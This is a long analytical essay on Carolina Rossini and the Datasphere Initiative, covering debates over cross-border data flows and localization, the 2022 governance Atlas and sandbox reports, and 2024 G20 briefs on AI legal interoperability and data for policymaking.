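# Carolina Rossini and the Datasphere Initiative on global data governance

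## The datasphere idea and Rossini's part in it, 2021–2022

The Datasphere Initiative is a non-profit organisation that works on data governance, meaning the laws, contracts, standards and practices that determine who may collect, hold, share and use data, and how. Its founders believe that the world's data, the people who use it and the rules they follow form a single system, the "datasphere", and that governments often do harm when each regulates its own part without the others. Carolina Rossini, a Brazilian technology lawyer, co-founded the Initiative with Bertrand de La Chapelle and Lorrayne Porciuncula.

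Rossini earned a law degree at the University of São Paulo in 2000 and a master's in intellectual property law at Boston University in 2008. Rossini has worked for the telecoms company Telefónica, Facebook, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge, where Rossini was vice-president for international policy. Rossini also sits on the boards of InternetLab in Brazil and Derechos Digitales in Chile. At the Datasphere Initiative, Rossini was Director of Partnerships and Research in 2022, though the World Economic Forum's profile *Carolina Rossini* gives the title as Director of Policy and Research. Boston University's *Carolina Rossini* page lists the directorship as a current job, while the *Carolina Rossini* page at UMass, where Rossini now directs public interest technology programmes, lists it as a past one. The Datasphere Initiative's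 *Our team* page, which is recent enough to include the 2025–2026 fellows, lists Rossini as "Senior Advisor and Co-founder", so the directorship has probably ended.

### Free flow, localization and sovereignty

The Initiative came out of an argument about data that crosses borders. A cross-border data flow is the movement of data between countries, or access from one country to data held in another. For example, one occurs every time a shop clerk in Recife opens a customer list stored on a server in Virginia. Data localization is a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside a country. Governments usually justify it on grounds of privacy, cybersecurity or sovereignty, according to the World Bank's *The fine line of data localization in digital trade*, and Brazil, India and Nigeria have each adopted several such requirements.

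Data sovereignty is a vaguer term, broadly meaning the claim of a state or community to decide how others may govern and use data connected with it. In *We Need to Talk About Data*, de La Chapelle and Porciuncula (2021) report that one person they consulted compared the term to a Rorschach test. They found cloud companies using it for a customer's control over encryption keys, indigenous peoples for authority over data about themselves, and governments for many purposes, from tax revenue to counter-espionage.

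That report was the forerunner of the datasphere project. De La Chapelle and Porciuncula wrote it while working at the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, where de La Chapelle was executive director and Porciuncula ran the data programme. Since 2012 the network had brought governments, internet companies and civil society groups together to discuss how national laws apply online. The two held interviews and roundtables, collected more than a hundred survey responses, and concluded that the supporters of "free flow" and of "sovereignty" were mostly talking past each other.

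The network incubated the new organisation for about a year, and the Initiative launched on 5 April 2022. Porciuncula (2022) said in the launch speech, *How the Datasphere helps us understand our relationship with data*, that people lacked words for the relations between data, institutions, contracts and code, and that naming the whole was the first step to changing it. The Initiative already had ten research fellows, an atlas of bodies working on data governance and a report on cross-border sandboxes.

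Rossini's documented part in the ideas of this period is small. De La Chapelle and Porciuncula alone signed both the 2021 report and the framing paper that followed it, so the argument below is theirs. One of the fellows thanks Rossini for review and input in a literature review. As a co-founder of the organisation, Rossini presumably agreed broadly with its premise.

### The argument of *Hello Datasphere*

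The framing paper, *Hello Datasphere*, starts from what economists call non-rivalry, which means that one person's use of data leaves just as much for everyone else. De La Chapelle and Porciuncula (2022) conclude that sharing data can create value on a scale that physical goods do not allow. In a simple example from their 2021 report, two people with one picture each swap copies and end up with four pictures between them instead of two. Non-rivalry makes wide sharing possible but does not guarantee it, because owners can still lock other people out.

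This is why they dislike the slogan "data is the new oil", which the mathematician Clive Humby coined in 2006. Oil is finite and sits under somebody's territory. A government that takes the comparison literally will want to hoard data at home as a scarce strategic asset, and de La Chapelle and Porciuncula see localization laws as a product of this thinking. They may overrate the slogan's influence, since their own 2021 list of government motives includes access to evidence in criminal cases and fear of foreign surveillance, neither of which depends on believing that data is like oil.

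The datasphere is defined as the complex system of "all types of data and their dynamic interactions with human groups and norms". "Norms" here covers treaties and statutes, but also licences, terms of service, technical standards and software code, so a platform that rewrites its terms of service is making norms much as a parliament does.

They then "postulate" that this system is a complex adaptive system, in which many agents adjust to one another, making the overall result hard to predict or control. In a flock of birds, the standard example, each bird responds to its neighbours and none decides the flock's shape. They add a complication that I think matters more than this example.

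Unlike birds, governments and large companies can change the rules for everyone else while still taking part themselves.

Governments have legitimate concerns about security, rights and economic development, but each legislates alone because no international body coordinates their responses. Others then copy the law or retaliate, leading to what the authors call a "legal arms race". Handling each policy area separately makes matters worse, because a fix for one problem creates another. The authors give the example of European privacy law, which limited access to Whois, the public register of who owns internet domains, and had unintended effects on security.

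Since commands from outside work badly on such a system, the paper recommends adjusting rules in small steps and watching what happens. It suggests a dialogue across sectors, then experiments such as transnational regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators and participants test a technology or practice against the rules under supervision for a limited time. Later, the major actors might make high-level mutual commitments, which would serve as "focal points", the economist Thomas Schelling's term for outcomes on which people converge without detailed agreement. The paper calls for "a proper set of incentives" for cooperation but does not specify any, and it is hard to see what would persuade a reluctant major power to take part.

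The definition builds directly on one by Bergé, Grumbach and Zeno-Zencovich. In *The ‘Datasphere’, Data Flows Beyond Control, and the Challenges for Law* (2018), they used the word for all the information on earth that people can capture in digital form and that machines store, move and transform. They distinguished it from cyberspace, by which they meant mainly networks, technical instruments and the social activity these allow. They also sorted the legal problems by whether the data is at rest in a physical location, in motion and open to combination with other data, or in action, as when it directs activities on a territory.

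In the 2018 version, law is outside the datasphere and has difficulty controlling it. De La Chapelle and Porciuncula included people and norms in the datasphere. Their complexity argument depends on this change, because information by itself does not adapt to anything. But the resulting concept excludes almost nothing, since it is difficult to name a human activity in 2022 that involved no data, no group and no norm. The change also made digital platforms less visible. Bergé and colleagues put platforms and their control over data flows near the centre of the problem, while in the later definition platforms are one sort of "human group" among many.

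### One localization rule, followed through

Suppose country A orders payment companies to keep all customer records on servers inside A. In the paper's terms, the data is the payment records, the groups are customers, companies and regulators in A and its neighbours B and C, and the new norm is A's storage law. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist notes in *The Global Battle for Data Control* (2026) that India has such a rule for payment data.

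A payment start-up in A, with its one server at home, loses nothing at first. It may even gain, since some foreign rivals will leave rather than build there. Then B and C pass the same rule, in retaliation or because A's seemed to work. The start-up has customers in all three countries, so it now needs a server site in each.

Some invented figures show the effect. If each site costs $100,000 a year and the start-up has sales of $2 million across the three countries, its storage bill rises from 5% of sales to 15% with three sites instead of one. A global company with $2 billion of sales in the same markets also pays $300,000 for its three sites, which is 0.015% of its sales. The start-up pulls out of B and C and the global company stays, so A's law has shrunk the industry that A wanted to protect. De La Chapelle and Porciuncula call this a "boomerang effect" in the 2021 report.

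The example assumes that the neighbours respond, that costs are mostly fixed per country, and that the firm trades abroad. If the start-up can rent local cloud space by the gigabyte, much of its disadvantage goes away. A payment company that sells only in A keeps its early gain, unless it relied on a foreign cloud service that has since left. So the argument is stronger for small exporters than for small firms in general.

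The OECD's *The Nature, Evolution and Potential Implications of Data Localisation Measures* (2023) draws on accounts from businesses in electronic payments, cloud computing and air travel, which said data localization raised their operating costs and exposed them to more fraud and cyberattacks. These companies have to comply with the rules, so they are likely to stress the drawbacks. Still, the reported security effects weaken the case of governments that justify localization on security grounds.

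### Has there been an arms race?

To show that data localization is spreading, the framing paper cites a count from ITIF, a Washington think tank. ITIF's *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally* (2021) counted 67 measures in 35 countries in 2017 and 144 in 62 countries in 2021. The OECD later counted close to 100 measures in 40 countries by early 2023. Its total is lower because it used a narrower method, not because localization declined, since more than half of the measures it counted had appeared since 2015. More than two thirds were of the strictest type, which requires local storage and forbids the data to leave.

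No later global count on the same basis seems to have replaced the OECD figure. The *Policy Intelligence Report* (2026) from the DCO, an intergovernmental body for the digital economy, still relied on it in March 2026. A more recent but narrower survey, Cullen International's *Global trends in cloud regulation* (2025), found that eight of 14 major jurisdictions require local storage of at least some personal data. Ferracane, González Ugarte and Rogaler (2025), in *Global Trends in Digital Trade Policies and Practices*, recorded over 5,000 restrictive measures in 146 countries, but this total covers a wider range of measures, including tariffs on equipment and internet shutdowns. They also warn that poorer countries do not always publish their rules online, so any count will miss some.

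Growth in the number of laws does not show that governments are reacting to one another, since they could all be responding separately to the same worry. Geist's account is better evidence because it follows a sequence. The US CLOUD Act asserts legal access to data wherever it is stored. In what Geist reads as a direct response, Canada's federal government proposed to keep its cloud data in Canada with providers beyond the reach of such laws. The US government then listed the proposal in its 2026 trade barriers report, which names more than 30 countries for restrictions on cross-border data. The previous year's report had not mentioned Canada in this connection.

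This looks much like the chain of reactions in *Hello Datasphere*. But the same US report counts El Salvador as a success because the country dropped a rule that credit histories must stay on site after American engagement in trade talks. So reactions can also undo localization, at least where one side has much more leverage. A more recent OECD review found that 44 countries introduced or deeply modified their rules on cross-border data between 2014 and 2025, yet average restrictions on digital trade fell in Africa and the Americas over the last decade while they rose in Europe and Asia-Pacific. The index behind these averages covers more than data rules, so it is an imperfect test, but the regional differences fit poorly with a single worldwide spiral.

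Arner, Castellano and Selga (2023) offer a rival explanation in *The Transnational Data Governance Problem*. They trace fragmentation to fundamental differences in how the United States, the European Union and China choose to control the digital world, and call the three positions irreconcilable. Dialogue and focal points should reduce fragmentation if it results mostly from poor coordination, but if the major powers knowingly want different things, dialogue will mainly clarify what they disagree about. The Canadian case has elements of both, because Canada was reacting to a foreign law and the two governments also want different rules.

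### Prediction or vocabulary?

The claim that the datasphere is a complex adaptive system yields few predictions. De La Chapelle and Porciuncula list the features of such systems, including feedback loops, path dependence and "structural unpredictability", and assert that the datasphere has them. They give no rule for how a government responds to a neighbour's law, so their framework cannot predict which laws will spread, how fast, or when a spiral will stop. Canada's resistance and El Salvador's retreat are equally consistent with the framework, so neither case tests it.

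The one fairly definite expectation, that everyone ends up worse off when governments copy each other's restrictions, does not require complexity theory. Ordinary game theory gives the same result if each of two governments does better by restricting, regardless of what the other does, but both do worse when both restrict than when neither does. There is also some tension between calling a system structurally unpredictable and being confident that localization will backfire in it. Proceeding in small, reversible steps is sensible advice, but it would be for any regulator unsure of the effects.

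Vocabulary can still be useful, and the best argument for "datasphere" is the state of research on data governance. Tim Davies (2022), in *Data Governance and the Datasphere Literature Review*, analysed more than 1,300 publications, mapping which authors other researchers cite together and which terms appear together. Use of "data governance" in academic titles and abstracts had grown almost fivefold between 2015 and 2021, but Davies did not find a coherent field. Computer scientists and health researchers dominated the literature. Business scholars used the term for a company's management of its own data, while social scientists used it for a public question. Legal terms were at the edge of the map, and work on indigenous data sovereignty formed a dense cluster with few links to the rest.

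The map covers only English-language work up to the end of 2021, and its citation patterns partly reflect who knows whom, but it still supports the complaint about silos. Davies suggests asking about datasets, human groups and norms before moving a governance scheme from one setting to another. For instance, a scheme for sharing hospital records relies on strong professional ethics among clinicians. It might not transfer to a company that trades in phone location data, which may hold equally sensitive records without a comparable profession handling them.

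Davies also asks whether it is useful to speak of one datasphere or many. People's lives are very unevenly digitised, and nearly three billion people had no internet connection at the time. This is a fair challenge to a theory that starts from a single global system. The criticism is friendly, since Davies was a fellow of the Initiative and de La Chapelle and Rossini reviewed the text.

### Power and the case for sovereignty

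*Hello Datasphere* says that the value chains linking people and data often involve "asymmetric power relations", and that a very large company can affect billions of people by changing a few algorithmic parameters. This addresses the worry that comparing the data economy to a flock makes it look leaderless. The paper places a particular duty to cooperate on the most influential actors and calls for "a fairer distribution of the created value" within and between countries.

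They leave out a means of getting there. Davies similarly observes that the model mentions the asymmetries but "stops short of detailed specification" of how to govern them. A duty to cooperate does little to restrain a company that profits from exclusive control of data, and the paper includes nothing on competition law or taxation that would change the company's incentives.

Maciel (2026), in *Data and Digital Trade Law*, agrees that data is non-rivalrous but argues that access to it and its benefits are increasingly concentrated, to the point where some scholars speak of "data colonialism". Maciel also shares the doubts about localization, because a data centre on national soil does not by itself create local value. But Maciel's remedy is to change how digital markets distribute value, through competition policy among other measures. Coordination between governments is only part of that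 remedy.

The estimated gains from coordination are large. The Global Solutions Initiative (2026) reports a scenario from the OECD and the World Trade Organization in which all economies adopt open data regimes with safeguards. In it, GDP rises by 1.77% globally and by over 4% in low and lower-middle-income economies. This partly answers the charge that openness serves only the rich. But the scenario assumes that everyone joins, which is the point in dispute, and a country's GDP can grow while a few firms keep most of the gain.

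The two authors are less hostile to sovereignty itself than their attack on localization might suggest. They say that cooperation should complement rights to self-determination, and in 2021 they treated indigenous claims and individual control over data as serious alternatives to state control. They probably understate the case of a state that faces a foreign government's legal reach. One person they consulted pointed out that a data centre inside the country gives police someone to arrest. Canada's proposal covers more than location. It also requires that the provider not be subject to foreign laws allowing access without Canada's consent. This supports the authors' view that who controls data matters more than where it is stored, but a government can accept that view and still conclude that it needs a sovereign cloud.

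## The 2022 reports on data organisations and cross-border sandboxes

Within two months of its launch, the Initiative published two long reports. Rossini led the *Datasphere Governance Atlas*, a survey of organisations that work on data governance. She also contributed a case study to *Sandboxes for data*, a guide to the cross-border regulatory experiments that de La Chapelle and Porciuncula had proposed in *Hello Datasphere*.

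### Building the Atlas

The Datasphere Initiative's *Datasphere Governance Atlas 2022* (2022) is a directory of 261 organisations and initiatives, with statistics on who they are and what they do. The Initiative's website credits it to Carolina Rossini and Barbara Lach. According to the acknowledgements, the two led the team under Porciuncula's supervision.

No complete list of data governance organisations exists, so the team could not draw a random sample. It built its own list between August 2021 and March 2022, starting with web searches, its own knowledge of the field and a Mozilla database of data governance initiatives. It then looked through each organisation's partners for others and asked practitioners which ones it had missed. To be included, an organisation needed a website and at least one of four aims: improving data governance in general, building trust through privacy and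 security, using data for social and economic development, or running a data repository. The team also included 41 intergovernmental bodies but left them out of the statistics.

The team coded the other 220 from their websites by type, headquarters, geographic scope, objective, activities, outcomes and sector. Rossini and Lach acknowledge that they accepted the organisations' descriptions of themselves without verifying them. The team sent the Atlas to 217 contacts and gave them a week to suggest corrections, but only six replied.

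### What the numbers support

Of the 220 organisations, 135 (61.4%) are non-governmental, 33 are coalitions, 29 are research bodies, 13 are private and 10 are governmental. Eighty-nine (40.5%) work on data governance in general, 64 (29.1%) run repositories, and the rest focus on development or trust.

The other percentages are based on a total of 200 organisations, not 220. The launch press release, the Datasphere Initiative's *New report uncovers the diverse communities seeking to impact global data governance* (2022), lists 24 organisations in the justice sector as 12% of the total, but 24 out of 220 is 10.9%. The figures for geographic scope, activities, outcomes and the other sectors also fit only a total of 200. Perhaps 20 organisations were not coded on these questions. The discrepancy matters little, since the 113 organisations with global aims are a majority either way (56.5% or 51.4%),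 and environment (40 organisations) and health (39) are still the most common sectors. Another 117 have no specific sector.

The regional findings have a bigger problem, which is clear once the percentages are turned back into counts.

| Region the organisations aim to affect | Organisations | Most common objective |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and Central Asia | 15 | Trust, including privacy and security (8) |
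| Sub-Saharan Africa | 10 | Data governance in general (7) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 | Data governance in general (4) |
| North America | 6 | Data repositories (3) |
| South Asia | 3 | Data governance in general (2) |

The Atlas has no organisation focused on the Middle East and North Africa and only one focused on East Asia and the Pacific, yet it calls the 100% non-governmental share in East Asia "particularly striking". In a signed post, *Mapping organizations in the data governance ecosystem*, Rossini treats the regional differences as "an indication of the types of needs and priorities of different regions". I don't think three North American repositories can support that conclusion.

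Rossini also points out that 137 of the 220 organisations have their headquarters in the Global North, and suggests that this shows where "funding, narrative hegemony and skills may be concentrated". That is plausible, but the team searched only in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and Rossini and Lach warn that the search may have missed organisations elsewhere, especially in Asia.

The sample gives even less support to Rossini's statement that non-governmental organisations primarily drive data governance work around the world. The team deliberately left out government open data portals and most companies that sell data management services. The percentages also exclude intergovernmental bodies, including the European Commission, which drafts EU data law. Each organisation in the percentages counts once, whatever its influence. AG Data Transparent, an American non-profit that had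 persuaded 37 companies to sign its principles on farm data, counts the same as a group that only publishes a blog.

A count like this can show that a field exists and help people in it find each other. Learning how data is governed would require knowing which rules bind data holders, who enforces them and whether anyone behaves differently because of them.

The material on intergovernmental bodies is more informative, although it comes from keyword searches of their websites. Almost all of these bodies had an open data portal, but most did not advocate a particular way of governing data. Those that adopted principles usually applied them only to themselves. This fits de La Chapelle and Porciuncula's complaint that no international body coordinates national rules.

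At the Initiative's launch, Rossini presented the Atlas as a source of common vocabulary, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Datasphere Initiative* (2022). The vocabulary consists mainly of the team's own coding categories and a list of terms, from "big data" to "transactional data", that it collected from websites but did not define. In the press release, Rossini made the more modest claim that the Atlas "adds to the body of research" on data use and governance.

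In the signed post, Rossini concludes that sectors and regions need to cooperate more. The team did not measure cooperation. The Atlas leaves several questions for later research, including how the initiatives relate to one another, which models of data governance exist, how global and national efforts could fit together, and whether actors in different sectors share any values.

### The 2025 edition

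Porciuncula, Tomlinson and Rozo-Paz (2025) wrote the second edition, *Datasphere Governance Atlas 2025*, and thank Rossini for contributions. They profiled 358 organisations and 62 funders, and a companion database, the Datasphere Observatory, lists 778 organisations in all. They again coded websites found through a non-random search in the same four languages, but the search lasted 16 months instead of eight, and the criteria now covered work on digital technologies and digital rights.

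The new edition describes a "surge" in actors, but its search was longer and used wider criteria, so it would have found more organisations even if the field had not grown. The non-governmental share fell from 61.4% to 44.1%, partly because the total now includes funders. Without them, the share is about 52%. The field has not moved south, although the regional figures might suggest it has. The new edition's 61% for the Global South refers to where entities direct their work, while the 62% for the Global North in 2022 referred to headquarters.

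The evidence that funding is scarce is somewhat stronger. One joint fund received more than 800 applications and supported eight projects, though low acceptance rates are common in open calls for grants.

The 2022 edition had no category for AI. In the 2025 edition, 71 of the 358 organisations (19.8%) work on AI, slightly fewer than work on the environment. AI is not among funders' five most common topics, a list led by democracy and governance. Porciuncula and colleagues discuss AI as a new source of data, since models now generate large amounts of it. Because the categories changed, comparing the two editions does not show how fast interest in AI grew.

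### Regulatory, operational and hybrid sandboxes

The other 2022 report, the Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for data*, had support from the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The UK government published it on 25 May. Porciuncula and the consultant Maria Farrell led the writing.

The word "sandbox" comes from software, where programmers run new code in an enclosed environment so that it cannot damage the main system. Financial regulators borrowed the idea for supervised trials of new products, which were the first regulatory sandboxes. A regulatory sandbox is a process of dialogue and guidance in which the regulator need not handle any data. An operational sandbox, such as the one Health Data Research UK opened to approved researchers, is a secure environment where participants work on real or pooled data. A hybrid sandbox combines the two, so regulators can examine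 a use of data as it happens.

The sandbox run by the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, is a good domestic example. In 2019 the ICO admitted FutureFlow, a start-up that analyses bank transactions to detect financial crime. FutureFlow had replaced customers' names with codes and wanted to settle a narrow legal question, whether the data now counted as anonymous. The work in the sandbox showed that someone could still re-identify the customers, and the ICO and FutureFlow worked out security measures to reduce the risk. FutureFlow left in August 2020 with its question answered.

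Regulatory sandboxes differ in how much leeway the regulator can give. Some regulators can only explain the rules. The Information Commissioner's Office can also issue a "letter of regulatory comfort", which relaxes enforcement without suspending the law. The Monetary Authority of Singapore can suspend some of its own rules during a test, which attracts firms but exposes consumers to more risk.

Sandboxes also differ in how directly their findings shape law. A regulator may contribute general lessons to policy debates or design the test to inform a specific future rule, as Germany's economic affairs ministry did with autonomous electric boats. Singapore's data protection commission has gone furthest. When its sandbox exposed a gap in the rules on using personal data for business innovation, a committee led by the private sector worked with the commission for about four months on a proposal,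 which then went through normal consultation and legislation. Porciuncula and Farrell warn that people who want tighter limits on data may be at a disadvantage in such a process, because they join only after industry has helped to write the draft.

Sandboxes also differ in the incentives they offer. Most participants get legal clarity and access to the regulator. Singapore's financial sandbox also pays half the cost of entry, up to S$500,000. Such funding helps small firms, but it may waste public money or break state aid rules where these exist. A sandbox that offers more leeway, influence or money is not necessarily better.

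### Designing one across borders

Porciuncula and Farrell set out six steps for regulators who want to work together:

1. Choose a partner with a reasonably similar legal system and an issue that matters equally to both.
2. Agree on goals, and state how much leeway each regulator has. One may only want to clarify its rules while the other hopes to change them.
3. Decide who makes decisions, who takes part and whom to consult. For health data this includes people who can speak for patients.
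4. Settle the format, length and funding.
5. Identify the risks, who is liable, and what binding commitments participants must make.
6. Fix the criteria for judging the results.

They suggest starting with two regulators and a few participants. One sample target is to take three innovations through the process within 24 months.

Rossini's case study on health data identifies a problem that such a sandbox might address. Data protection law may entitle a patient to have every copy of a record deleted, but deleting every copy can be impossible once researchers have downloaded the record. The study proposes linking a regulatory sandbox to a trusted research environment, a secure system in which researchers analyse data and take away only the findings. It does not report a trial, so the following case is hypothetical.

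Suppose a hospital network in countries A and B wants to know whether a heart drug works less well in people with kidney disease. Each country's hospitals keep their own records, and researchers in either country send the same analysis to both and get back only totals. Neither country's regulator is sure whether letting researchers abroad analyse records this way counts as a transfer of data under its law.

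Each regulator has authority over the records in its own jurisdiction, and ethics committees and health ministries keep their own powers. The regulators can set up a joint steering group, but it has no legal powers beyond those its members already have. If A's regulator can issue a comfort letter and B's can only give advice, the network gets some protection from enforcement in A but none in B.

The first run produces a table by age and town in which one group contains only two patients, whom a neighbour might recognise. The regulators tell the network to withhold any group smaller than ten. In the fourth month, a patient in A withdraws. The hospital deletes the patient's record, so later analyses omit it. This would be much harder if researchers held their own copies. But an average published in the third month still includes the patient's data, and A's regulator has to decide whether its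 law allows this.

At the end, A's regulator publishes guidance that remote analysis of this kind is not a transfer. B's regulator concludes that, under its statute, such analysis plainly is a transfer. The regulator can recommend an amendment, but only B's legislature can pass one. Researchers in B can therefore go on analysing A's records, while researchers in A need the usual approval to analyse B's.

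### The limits of another country's law

B's statute illustrates the main difficulty, which is that a sandbox in one country cannot suspend another country's law, and some regulators cannot suspend even their own. Porciuncula and Farrell's main solution is to choose partners and questions in a "sweet spot", where national laws differ enough to cause trouble but not so much that the regulators cannot cooperate. Each government would then enforce the participants' commitments at home, if necessary under a legal structure agreed in advance.

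This is a sensible answer when the law is unclear, but it does much less when the law clearly forbids the project. The report leaves open whether sandboxes could loosen data localization rules, what internationally binding commitments the parties could make, and how people harmed by a test could get those commitments enforced. It also acknowledges that governments adopt localization for reasons a sandbox may not address, including national competitiveness, police access and security. And if Arner and colleagues are right that the United States, the European Union and China want different things from data governance, a success between two like-minded regulators would be weak evidence that sandboxes can work in the hardest cases.

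### The record

When the report came out, no cross-border regulatory sandbox for data was fully operational. The closest was a pilot that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, had proposed in 2019. It would have let companies apply to send personal data between participating countries under binding safeguards, but Porciuncula and Farrell found no information on whether anyone had put it into practice. Singapore, Chile and New Zealand had endorsed data sandboxes in a 2020 trade agreement but had not yet set one up.

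Cross-border sandboxes were slightly further along in finance. A network of more than 50 financial regulators had accepted two firms for cross-border testing, one of which works on standard ways to report measures such as carbon capture. The network expected results in 2022. Central banks in eight countries, most of them Pacific islands, planned a shared sandbox the same year. The report's statement that cross-border sandboxes have "proven potential" to bring regulators together was premature, because none of these projects had reported results.

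According to the Datasphere Initiative's *What are sandboxes and how could they address cross-border data challenges?*, speakers at the launch event raised doubts about cost, funding and scale, and Porciuncula appealed for partners to run pilots. Three years later, Porciuncula and colleagues still listed sandboxes among the tools that exist but need support to scale. It is unclear whether any cross-border data sandbox has run since the 2022 report. The report's best evidence comes from domestic cases such as FutureFlow, where one regulator could decide alone.

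## The 2024 G20 proposals on AI law and data

A sandbox leaves each country's law in place, so anyone who wants to run an AI system lawfully in two countries eventually has to deal with both countries' laws. Rossini took up this problem in 2024, when Brazil chaired the G20 group of major economies. According to UMass Amherst (2024), she co-wrote three policy briefs, on compatible AI laws, data for policymaking and AI sandboxes, for Think20 (T20), the network of think tanks that submits proposals to the G20. The Datasphere Initiative lists only the sandbox brief among the T20 papers it contributed to, so the other two are better treated as their authors' views than as the organisation's.

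### Technical and legal interoperability

J. Carlos Lara and Rossini wrote the brief on AI laws, *Enhancing Legal and Jurisdictional Interoperability for Artificial Intelligence*, which T20 Brasil published. They distinguish technical interoperability from legal interoperability. Technical interoperability lets different AI systems work together and share data and functions. Legal interoperability means that countries' laws are compatible enough for a system to operate lawfully across them. One can exist without the other. For example, two hospitals may store scans in the same format but be legally barred from exchanging them. Hospitals in two countries with identical privacy laws may also use software that cannot open each other's files.

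Lara and Rossini describe legal interoperability as "harmonization", which suggests making the rules alike. Countries can instead keep different rules and agree to accept each other's. The brief recommends both approaches without comparing them, although they leave countries with quite different degrees of control.

Lara and Rossini argue that AI laws vary widely, so companies working in several countries face conflicting demands and cross-border collaboration suffers. Developing countries are also short of money and expertise. Lara and Rossini see some convergence to build on, citing research that found data protection laws in the BRICS countries becoming more compatible. In October 2023, Singapore and the United States also mapped Singapore's AI testing framework onto an American framework for managing AI risk. But both frameworks are voluntary, and matching them is much easier than reconciling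 laws. The brief contains no example of a useful AI system that conflicting laws kept out of a poorer country, and no estimate of what the conflicts cost.

### The six recommendations

Lara and Rossini ask the G20 to:

1. Lead the creation of a global framework for AI governance that covers data as well as algorithms. A task force of governments, companies, academics, technical experts and civil society would spend several years on a roadmap.
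2. Support adaptive regulation, which lets regulators test rules quickly and adjust them.
3. Develop common standards for data protection, privacy, liability, transparency and accountability, founded on human rights, and support mutual recognition agreements.
4. Hold companies to international human rights law, while respecting national democratic decisions and existing laws on privacy and access to information.
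5. Launch training and technical assistance for developing countries, and promote South-South cooperation, in which those countries share expertise and technology with one another.
6. Bring affected groups, such as indigenous peoples and young people, into policymaking, and support regional initiatives.

The task force is the most concrete of these proposals, but it would produce only a roadmap to a framework, and the G20 has no power to make law. Lara and Rossini set no deadline or budget. South-South cooperation might matter sooner. A regulator that cannot examine AI systems on its own has little choice but to rely on foreign assessments, but regulators in neighbouring countries with similar patients and budgets could share the work.

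### Mutual recognition in a hospital

The brief covers mutual recognition in a single sentence. G20 members would accept each other's AI regulations and policies "as equivalent or compatible", which would reduce barriers to cross-border AI. Countries could also make a narrower agreement to accept each other's test results but keep their own rules.

Suppose a hospital in Manaus buys an AI system that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis, and an assessment body in country A has already approved it. The agreements in this example are also invented, but the example shows how much depends on the type of recognition.

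| Question | Brazil recognises A's assessments | Brazil recognises A's rules as equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Whose rules must the system meet? | Brazil's | A's |
| Who tests it? | A body in A | A body in A |
| What does Brazil give up? | Repeating the tests | Its own requirements in the area covered |

Suppose Brazil requires developers to report accuracy for each racial group and country A does not. If Brazil recognises only A's assessments, the assessment body in A must run that test before the system can go to Manaus, but if Brazil recognises A's rules as equivalent, the test is not required.

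Either way, Brazil accepts A's finding that the system passed. This saves the developer money and spares Brazil's regulator work that it may not have the staff to do. But a pass in A does not show that the system is good enough for Manaus. For example, the system might detect 90% of tuberculosis cases in both places, while one in 1,000 patients screened has the disease in A and one in 50 has it in Manaus. Among 10,000 patients in each place, it would miss one case in A and 20 in Manaus. If the hospital's older X-ray machines cut detection to 75%, it would miss 50 in Manaus. So someone in Brazil still needs to test the system on local scans before doctors rely on it.

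Brazil also has to answer questions that a product assessment does not cover. If the system sends scans to a server in A, Brazil's data protection law still applies to the transfer. Courts need to know whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor pays when the system misses a case. Because the developer will probably update the system, a sensible agreement would specify which updates need a new assessment. It would also require A to pass on reports of failures and let Brazil suspend use of the system while it investigates.

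### Who gains from common rules?

Lara and Rossini warn that common standards could leave less room for rules that suit local needs, and that harmonisation could benefit multinationals while infringing on national sovereignty. They also point out that civil society groups want effective protection of human rights, which similar laws do not guarantee, and are not complaining about a lack of harmony.

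The point about multinationals needs qualification, because fixed compliance costs weigh most on small firms, as with the payment start-up that suddenly needed servers in three countries. Common rules could therefore help a small Brazilian exporter more, relative to its size, than a global company. The larger danger is probably that big companies and rich governments will have too much say in writing the rules, since they can afford to send experts to a task force for several years and many civil society groups cannot.

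The brief's safeguards are its human rights basis, its respect for national democratic decisions and its call for wide participation. These aims are reasonable but would not settle the hospital case. Brazil and A could honour the same human rights treaties and still disagree about testing by racial group. The third recommendation would then be a reason to remove the barrier and the fourth a reason to keep Brazil's rule, and Lara and Rossini do not explain how to choose between them. It would help to treat common standards as a minimum that any country may exceed, and to recognise test results without treating the underlying rules as equivalent. The brief proposes neither, so its safeguards do not yet resolve the objection it raises.

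In a brief for a UN working group, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network that works on data for development, recommends common technical standards for national data systems. It would leave the rules on access and reuse to each country, because uniform rules for data flows could deepen existing inequalities. Applied to AI, this approach would protect Brazil's stricter test but leave in place most of the legal conflicts that Lara and Rossini want to remove.

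### Comparable data for digital policy

T20 Brasil also published the second brief, *Advancing Global Digital Policy with Data*, by Rossini, Rafael Escalona Reynoso and Mariam Chaduneli, which is about the statistics that governments use to make digital policy. More than 60 of 195 countries are missing from the 2023 Network Readiness Index, which compares how well economies use digital technology, because they lack the necessary data. The brief lists Sudan, Sierra Leone and Belize among the countries that are struggling. Some have unreliable electricity or few trained analysts, and in others the agencies that collect data do not pass it on properly to the organisations that publish it.

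The paper's nine recommendations include G20 support for a standard roadmap for collecting data, adapted to countries with unusual circumstances, along with training, better tools and agreements to use data held by companies and other non-state bodies. The paper also repeats a comparison Rossini made in 2023 between data and physical infrastructure such as roads and bridges.

They also discuss trade-offs and recommend a balance for each, usually without specifying who should strike it or how. Rigid standards may miss local conditions, faster reporting may be less accurate, and expensive technology may widen the gap between countries if local skills do not keep up. Partnerships with companies raise questions of privacy and ownership.

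There is a strong case for better statistics and a weaker one for joining an index. A health ministry may learn more from a reliable count of its clinics with internet access than from a national ranking. The authors claim that inclusion in indices attracts foreign investment, but the source they cite on investor trust is a guide to environmental, social and governance ratings, which usually score companies. Rossini co-founded the Portulans Institute, which publishes the main example, the Network Readiness Index, with Oxford's Saïd Business School.

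### Should AI governance start with data?

Lara and Rossini ask in only one sentence that a global AI framework cover data as well as algorithms. Other researchers have made this argument at much greater length, though not all with the same goals.

In *Toward AI Governance That Works*, Stefaan Verhulst of the research centre GovLab and Friederike Schüür, who leads data governance at UNICEF, argue that most international efforts manage what AI systems produce, while many of the causes of harm lie in how people collect, share and look after data. They want governments to act earlier in the process, and they recommend stewardship, in which someone takes responsibility for a data set and its uses, and data commons, which are pools of data under shared rules. They propose a single system that governs both data and outputs.

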